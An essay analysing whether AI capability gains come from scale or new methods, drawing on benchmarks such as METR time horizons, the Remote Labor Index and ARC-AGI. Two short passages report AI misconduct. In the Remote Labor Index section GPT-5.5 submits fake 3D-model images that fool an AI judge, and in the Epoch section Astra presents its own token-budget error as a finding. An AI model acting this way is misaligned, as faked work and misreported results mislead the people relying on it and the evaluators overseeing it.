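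Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of a set of problems, but each attempt at one of those succeeds only 2% of the time. It solves 1.6% of the set with one attempt per problem and almost 80% with 256. After training, it can solve only 60% of the set, but each attempt at one of those problems succeeds 70% of the time, so it solves 42% with one attempt and 60% with 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as people then practiced it, mostly made existing solutions more likely. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did add new ones.

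One objection is that lucky guesses could explain the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. When other researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where passing the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

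Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. So this training can add abilities, at least in small models, although it may often fail to.

The distinction is also less clear in long tasks, where errors at each step add up. Training that makes every step more reliable could turn a model that almost never finishes such a task into one that usually does. Its users would say it had gained an ability, even though it had learned no new steps.

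A fair test of Pachocki's claim would give a weak and a strong base model the same later training. Khatri's comparison of two model sizes comes close to this. The stronger model kept its advantage and had a higher performance ceiling, so pretraining evidently limits the performance that reinforcement learning can reach. But the ceiling also moved when the researchers changed the training recipe, so pretraining isn't the only thing that determines it.

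### Effective compute

Effective compute combines scale and method in one number by multiplying the compute developers use by the gain from more efficient algorithms. A new method that reaches the old result with a third of the arithmetic raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of processors would.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute from three factors. Each year, hardware gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over six years at the unrounded rates, hardware and spending would multiply compute by about 2,800, and algorithms would become about 730 times as efficient. Both parts are large, so the strict reading of scaling leaves out much of what developers have done.

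The figure for algorithms is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate, based on many benchmarks, of a sixfold gain each year. At that rate, algorithms would contribute a factor of nearly 47,000 over six years, more than hardware and spending combined.

They attribute the efficiency gains largely to many small changes, as the broad reading requires. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, casts doubt on this. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the best-known innovations from small models one at a time, and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature added a further factor of less than 10, for a total below 100.

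Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute. Suppose two designs do equally well at some small scale, and from there the part of the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. With a thousand times the compute, the new design is 4 times as efficient, meaning the old one would need 4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. With a billion times the compute, it is 63 times as efficient.

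Gundlach and colleagues could explain a factor of 6,930 by including effects of this kind. This total depends heavily on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a leading model.

If they are right, scale has no fixed share of the progress, because the transformer would have helped little on the computers of 2012 and today's computers would be much less useful without it. A developer who kept the 2012 recipe and only scaled it up would have fallen further behind with every increase in compute. The broad reading is also somewhat doubtful, because a single large idea accounts for most of the gain.

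### One speed-up or two?

The ECI offers another way to look for the effect of new methods, through sudden changes in its trend. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. No model has to take all of them, because the index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

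where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. With *a* = 0.15, a model 10 points better should get 82%, and one 20 points better 95%. The size of a point depends on this formula, so a steady trend in ECI need not mean steady growth in intelligence.

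Estimates of when the trend changed, and by how much, depend on how analysts divide the data. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the change in April 2024. Epoch has also compared reasoning models, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, with other models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two fits to Anthropic's own index that differ only in where the trend breaks.

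| Data | Start of faster trend | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best models | April 2024 | 8 | 15 |
| ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | September 2024 | 6 | 14 |
| Anthropic's index, break at Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| Anthropic's index, break at Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 |

The last row shows that a recent break is weak evidence, since the one there relies on a jump of about 8 points in two months.

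The April date is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because none existed yet. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. That trend sped up around February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster line. These early dates may partly result from how the lines were fitted. Two lines that must meet can't show a sudden jump in September, so the second has to start rising earlier. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that two separate lines, with a jump between them, predicted later results best on three of its four measures. It also cautions that developers expanded reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and written-out reasoning over the same few months, so the data can't separate their effects.

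The cause of the 2025 break is more disputed. METR thinks AI help with research caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. nostalgebraist objects that if reinforcement learning had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI help had doubled it again in 2025, the industry should be moving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company sped up once. OpenAI did so in 2024 and pulled ahead, which made its trend look like the industry's. Anthropic showed no change then, but roughly doubled its pace in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests the simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

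The public scores support the claim about OpenAI. Its models gained about 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and about 12 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. OpenAI also had capable coding agents, so if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, you would expect some effect on OpenAI's. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reasoning training, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist needs to explain why the speed-up took most of another year. METR also saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check. The public record doesn't rule out either explanation, and each could account for part of the 2025 speed-up.

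### Why loss and capability disagree

OpenAI's ECI trend has stayed steady even though its pretraining loss started falling much faster in early 2026. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes. They think capability depends on both how well the base model predicts each token and how effectively the finished model uses many tokens to work on a problem. The ECI's benchmarks don't limit how much a model can write, so improving either ability can raise its score.

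On this account, OpenAI's models improved mostly in their use of tokens during 2024 and 2025, while the loss barely changed. In 2026 the loss fell quickly. Capability would have sped up too if the use of tokens had kept improving at the old rate, so perhaps that improvement slowed. The authors offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It could be tested by making models answer without any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should follow the loss, with little progress before 2026 and a sharp rise afterwards.

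In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov separates the effects of scale and new methods by predicting each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. When two models have the same loss, the newer one scores 6.9 points higher for each year between their releases. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference.

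Each half of this progress combines scaling and new methods. Gains at a fixed loss come partly from larger reinforcement learning runs and longer reasoning, which are forms of scaling. The falling loss reflects better data and designs as well as more compute. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. But it does show that a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have missed about half of the progress in open models.

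### Was reasoning training a new idea?

Reasoning training looks incremental because its parts were not new. Reinforcement learning is decades old, researchers had been asking language models to think step by step since 2022, and the network remained a transformer. But the effect of combining them looks more like a breakthrough. Epoch AI calls reasoning training "a major algorithmic innovation" and thinks it plausibly produced a larger gain than the transformer did on the tests Epoch used.

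If algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of ordinary progress. That is a lot for one change, but small improvements could add up to the same gain. More unusually, progress stayed faster afterwards. Reasoning training gave developers a new input to scale, and they could increase it very quickly because they had hardly used it before. Ord's figures suggest that this advantage may not last.

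Developers got past a long flat stretch in pretraining by recombining methods they already had. If that was an increment, the broad reading of "incremental scaling" has passed its hardest test so far. Critics who say that lasting memory needs a new idea would then have to explain why it can't be achieved the same way.

If the reasoning model was a new idea, the broad reading failed in 2024, and Sutskever and Hassabis are right that scale needs occasional breakthroughs. Forecasters should then ask how often such ideas arrive, as well as how fast compute grows. The transformer dates from 2017 and the first reasoning model from 2024. If breakthroughs kept arriving seven years apart, the first of the one or two that Hassabis thinks are missing would come in about 2031, and the second, if needed, in about 2038. But two cases are far too few to establish a rate, and AI agents may shorten the wait.

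The strict reading doesn't describe how developers reached current systems, whichever answer is right. Pretraining alone might still have been enough with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that matching o1 with pretraining alone would have taken only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o used, which is within developers' reach. Matching the models of 2026 that way would probably take far more, and Epoch doubts that enough text exists for a run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025.

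## Do the gains spread to abilities in general?

The checkable tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning come mainly from mathematics and programming. Practicing them might make a model better at teaching, law and everything else, or it might improve only the skills being trained. Benchmark scores would rise either way. A model trained in enough separate skills would meet the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, but not Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

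### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Mostly between 2022 and 2024, researchers disputed whether scaling produces new abilities all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Optimists could hope that the next model would suddenly gain whatever was missing, though skeptics could answer that nobody had grounds to expect it.

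In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford attributed apparent emergent abilities to how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives a point for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Model | Each digit right | Whole answer right |
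|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3% |
| D | 80% | 11% |
| E | 90% | 35% |
| F | 99% | 90% |

The models improve steadily at single digits, but the share of whole answers they get right stays near zero up to model C and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct answers, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

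OpenAI used the same insight to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is 10 log *p*, so small early gains become visible on a logarithmic scale. The company extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate from models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, however. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, found that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a simple retrieval task that a transformer can't solve unless it has enough layers, however the task is scored. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tests, even with partial credit, models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

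Both sides were therefore partly right, but they were arguing about whether people can predict new abilities. Smooth improvement in arithmetic doesn't show whether the same training improved other abilities.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put many tasks on one scale. METR times skilled people on each task and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind gives the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours as

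1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon, at which the chance is 50%, and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. With *β* = 1 and a horizon of 27 hours, the model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 90% of those that take 3.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time-horizon measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The increase amounts to five doublings in about 20 months, or one about every four months. METR's fitted trend is slightly faster, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

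The 27-hour figure is rough. METR had to add longer tasks because the old ones had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No one had been observed completing some of the longest tasks, so METR had to guess how long they would take a person.

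The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor as well, but the doubling time stays the same.

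ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would take a typical person longer than METR's figures suggest, and progress would have been faster than the graph's slope shows.

Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but the rise since March 2025 started above 30 minutes.

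All of this concerns software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons differed more than a hundredfold between domains. They were about two minutes for computer use and an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning. Most were growing exponentially, though the horizon for driving grew more slowly.

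If one underlying ability were increasing, you would expect similar growth in unrelated fields. Writing in Transformer, a critic of METR objects that many of the human times are guesses and that the leading developers tune their models for all of these benchmarks. In that case, the growth would reflect many separate training efforts that happened to run at the same time. We can't tell from the trends alone which explanation is right.

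### From test problems to open ones

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems have answers such as large numbers, which a program can check but a model is unlikely to guess. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch considers the tier saturated.

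Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that researchers have found test questions in the training data of many models. OpenAI paid for much of the math benchmark FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so a skeptic might discount an OpenAI model's high score on it.

Open problems avoid this difficulty, because nobody had an answer for the model to learn. AI systems solved several famous ones in the last weeks of 2026:

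- On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The permanent and the determinant are two similar ways of combining a square table of numbers into one. The determinant is easy to compute, and the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.
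- On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains that the problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude's counterexample proves that the answer is no.
- OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed on December 4. According to GeekRadar, the company's model constructed spaces that can be continuously deformed into the four-dimensional sphere and back, but never smoothly.

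These problems come from complexity theory, analysis and topology, which use quite different methods, so the models' ability is probably not confined to one area of mathematics. But mathematics as a whole is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, because few other fields have anything like a proof checker.

### Work that clients would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, whose design is described in Xinzhiyuan's Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (2026), covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a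 reasonable client would accept it.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. These results are probably the best evidence that the gains reach beyond mathematics and code, since no program can check whether a client would like an animation.

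Part of the rise came from the harness. In July the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, while the other models were limited to $50. Both changes count as scaling under the broad reading, but they make it harder to tell how much the model itself had improved.

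The Center for AI Safety also tested whether AI could replace the human evaluators and found that it couldn't. The automated judge ranked the models roughly correctly but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

This matters for training as well as testing. When no program can check a model's work, developers may use an AI judge to reward it. If the judge accepts fake pictures, training makes the model more likely to produce them. Human judges are more reliable, but reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can give.

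The results also limit what we can infer from a time horizon. Unlike in programming, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for the agents. A model that can do 27-hour programming tasks may therefore fail to make a logo that takes a designer an afternoon.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Opponents of the scaling hypothesis say the gains are concentrated in tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own finding that progress sped up on three of four measures. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

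METR's November tests included some of that harder work. In two examples described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, although these abilities lag behind.

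In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from their own workplace and graded the results as they would an employee's (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person who submitted any of this work would have had to redo it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

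A programmer might have caught that mistake with an automatic test, but nobody had written one, so Astra had to detect the suspicious result on its own. The newest models don't seem to have solved the problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that they lead Epoch's capabilities index but still don't meet Epoch's standard for employees.

But AI has improved here too. In an earlier trial in February, it failed every task an Epoch researcher gave it. By October, Fable 5.1 made basic charts so well that Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

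The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating the trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks, which is 133 times shorter.

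The choice of an 80% success rate accounts for much of this gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters on the simple curve above. So Naam is right that real work is harder than the benchmarks, but a factor of ten seems closer to the truth than a factor of 133. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of ten is a lag of about a year, if performance on real work improves as fast.

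### How uneven are the models?

The differences are fairly small among fields where work is easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, the gap is about five months of progress at the recent rate of roughly 15 points a year.

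Results from a wider range of fields don't fully fit the opponents' account. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall even though it did badly at software engineering, one of the easiest fields to train for. However, Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most useful, and left out others, such as government and real estate.

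Fable 5.2 made one of its largest gains on the Remote Labor Index, which people judge, so its progress does not seem limited to tasks with objective scoring. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the older Opus 5.5 still beats it on two other tests in which a judge assesses the finished work.

The best evidence on unfamiliar work comes from tasks that could not have been in the training data. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which there seem to be no public instructions. The model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and wrote six working games on its first attempt. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy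 game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

The keyboard and the game give quick feedback, so a model can find its mistakes by trying things. Mollick's other request, to recreate a famous literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, had no such feedback. Fable 5.2 first produced an accurate website that Mollick found joyless, then a children's game with bells. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

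This suggests that the division depends more on whether mistakes become apparent in the work itself than on the subject. In most mathematics and programming they do, but every profession includes both kinds of work.

### What would show that ability transfers?

High scores in many fields can't prove that ability transfers between them, because developers train models on many fields at once. A proper test has to control what the model is trained on.

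Transfer can be measured as a share of the gain from direct training. For example, a base model might score 40 out of 100 on legal advice, as graded by lawyers who don't know who wrote it. One copy is then trained only on mathematics and programming, and another directly on legal advice with the same compute. If the copy trained on legal advice reaches 60, a score of 55 for the other copy would mean that three-quarters of the gain had transferred, while a score of 42 would mean that only a tenth had.

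Repeating the test with larger models would make it much more informative. If the share rises from a tenth to a half and then to three-quarters, scale is producing general ability. If it stays at a tenth, developers must train models on each kind of work separately. The broad reading could still be true in that case, but progress would depend on finding reliable graders for every kind of work.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Huan's team then trained a small open model, with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved it in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in those fields. So whether ability transfers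 depends on the training method as well as the subject.

Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues came closest to the full test in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They trained models on six fields, separately and together. Training on other fields improved the models' performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that text, improved substantially only when the models were trained on those fields directly.

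This supports Pachocki's view that later training brings out what pretraining put there. It also suggests that gains will spread most easily to abilities that are well covered in the pretraining text. Practice in mathematics may well improve legal reasoning, for example, because there are millions of pages of it. It may do less for a nurse's ability to notice that a quiet patient is getting worse, because much less has been written about how nurses do this.

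The two sides disagree most about whether gains transfer from checkable work to work that only an expert can judge. That study doesn't measure this, because all six of its fields had checkable answers. The leading developers haven't published a test of this transfer for their own models. Such a test would need far less compute than a large training run, but the developer would have to keep a whole field out of reinforcement learning and pay experts to grade the results.

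## Can scaled systems learn from few examples, keep learning and handle the physical world?

Critics who say that scaled systems will still lack something usually mean the ability to learn from a few examples, to retain what they learn on the job, or to handle physical objects, all of which a five-year-old can do.

### Words heard and tokens read

Children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. The gap has since grown. A large model now trains on at least 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, according to LeCun's figures. A person might encounter close to 100 million words in their first 13 years, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, which is about 21,000 a day. At that pace, it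 would take about two million years to hear 15 trillion words.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on either 100 million or 10 million words, using any method they like. The organizers test the models mainly on grammar and simple language understanding. A typical question checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to "The keys to the cabinet is here". *BabyLLM Challenge Findings* reports that the first winner did better on three of four evaluations than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens.

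A network can learn English grammar from roughly as many words as a person hears. But *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with training compute, even though the amount of text was capped. One way to use more compute is to train on the same text many times, which a child can't do with speech. The 2025 round allowed at most ten passes. In the second round, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. Good grammar is also far from general intelligence, since no BabyLM winner could draft a contract or fix a program.

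Larger models learn more from each token. Under Epoch AI's corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model with 1 billion parameters needs a trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.26, while one with 100 billion parameters needs only about 18 billion. But even an infinitely large model would need about 11 billion tokens to reach that loss, roughly eighty times the amount of language a 13-year-old has heard. The formula assumes that models read each token once, and I wouldn't trust it far outside the range of model sizes that DeepMind trained. Still, it suggests that increasing size alone won't let models learn from as little language as a child does.

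Evolution could have given the child a very good way of learning, plus a few expectations, such as that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. But it could hardly have passed on the equivalent of a trained network, because the genome is too small to contain much knowledge. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and most of them have little to do with the brain. A network with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. So the common argument that evolution gave the child a head start, and that the child's learning should therefore be compared with that of a model after pretraining, is only partly right.

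That is a reason not to count models' slow start against them, but it is also a problem for the strict reading. If children learn quickly because evolution found a better learning method, developers may have to find one too.

### The ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, run by the ARC Prize foundation that Chollet co-founded, compare people and models on rules that neither has met before. Versions 1 and 2 show the solver a few pairs of colored grids. For example, the first grid in each pair might have several scattered shapes and a single dot in the corner, while the second has only the largest shape, in the dot's color. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to fill in the second, square by square. Each puzzle has a different rule, and version 2 combines rules more often. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that people with no training could solve every version 2 puzzle.

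Version 3 of the ARC-AGI benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover what each action does and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases the score on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. If people need 40 actions to finish a level and a model needs 80, the model's efficiency is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25%.

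The table shows how the scores changed. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet on the o3 result. The Opus 4.8 figures are from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 2025 scores on version 2 are from ARC Prize (2025). For version 3, the first two scores are from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

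| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | Under $10,000 for the whole test |
| 1 | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| 2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | $31 |
| 2 | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
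| 2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $475 |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% | $342 |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% | – |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's memory settings | 100% | – |

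According to *Schema* (2026), the cost per game for version 3 is the total bill divided by 55, the number of games in ARC Prize's official scoring set. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, so Astra cost 26 times as much per game at its best score.

But prices fall quickly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. If each processor rents for 80 cents an hour and the test has 240 puzzles, the system costs 16 cents a puzzle to run. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component, which is the kind of progress we would expect on the broad reading.

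The most surprising result is that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. A scaled-up language model now beats ordinary people at unfamiliar games on the measure of learning efficiency that Chollet's foundation designed.

Critics can still question how unfamiliar the games were. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, when given puzzles only as numbers, used the correct ARC color for each number without being told which color it stood for. ARC Prize concluded that models had learned from a lot of ARC data, and that even a well-designed secret test loses some of its value if it closely resembles the public examples. The same could be true of version 3, since any developer can study its 25 public games.

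Some very small systems also do better on ARC than they should if quick learning required scale. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on version 2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.3% of version 2's public puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the winning network of 2025, it reached 31.5%. These systems are far behind the leaders and can do little besides these puzzles, but they show that part of what ARC measures doesn't require pretraining on internet text.

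ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Leading models scored in the low single digits or worse when versions 2 and 3 came out. If models finished before version 4's release do about as well on it as ordinary people, it will be hard to argue that scaling only adds stored skill. If they score near zero again and catch up only after developers can practice on the format, then the gains on earlier versions were mostly specific to those versions' formats.

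### Learning within a conversation, and from notes

A system can store what it learns in its context window, in files or in its parameters. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. Anything in it can affect the next token, so a model can learn the rules of a game from that text without changing its parameters, but it loses them when the text drops out. Many leading models have windows of a million tokens, which would hold as many words as a child hears in about five weeks. An agent that reasons at length fills one much sooner. Longer windows also take much more computation. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons.

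Developers fit more into the context window through compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company turned on compaction and let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Astra's results show how much this kind of memory matters. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% under that harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's memory settings. Raising reasoning effort to the maximum under the standard harness brought the score to only 62.7%, so better memory helped more than extra reasoning.

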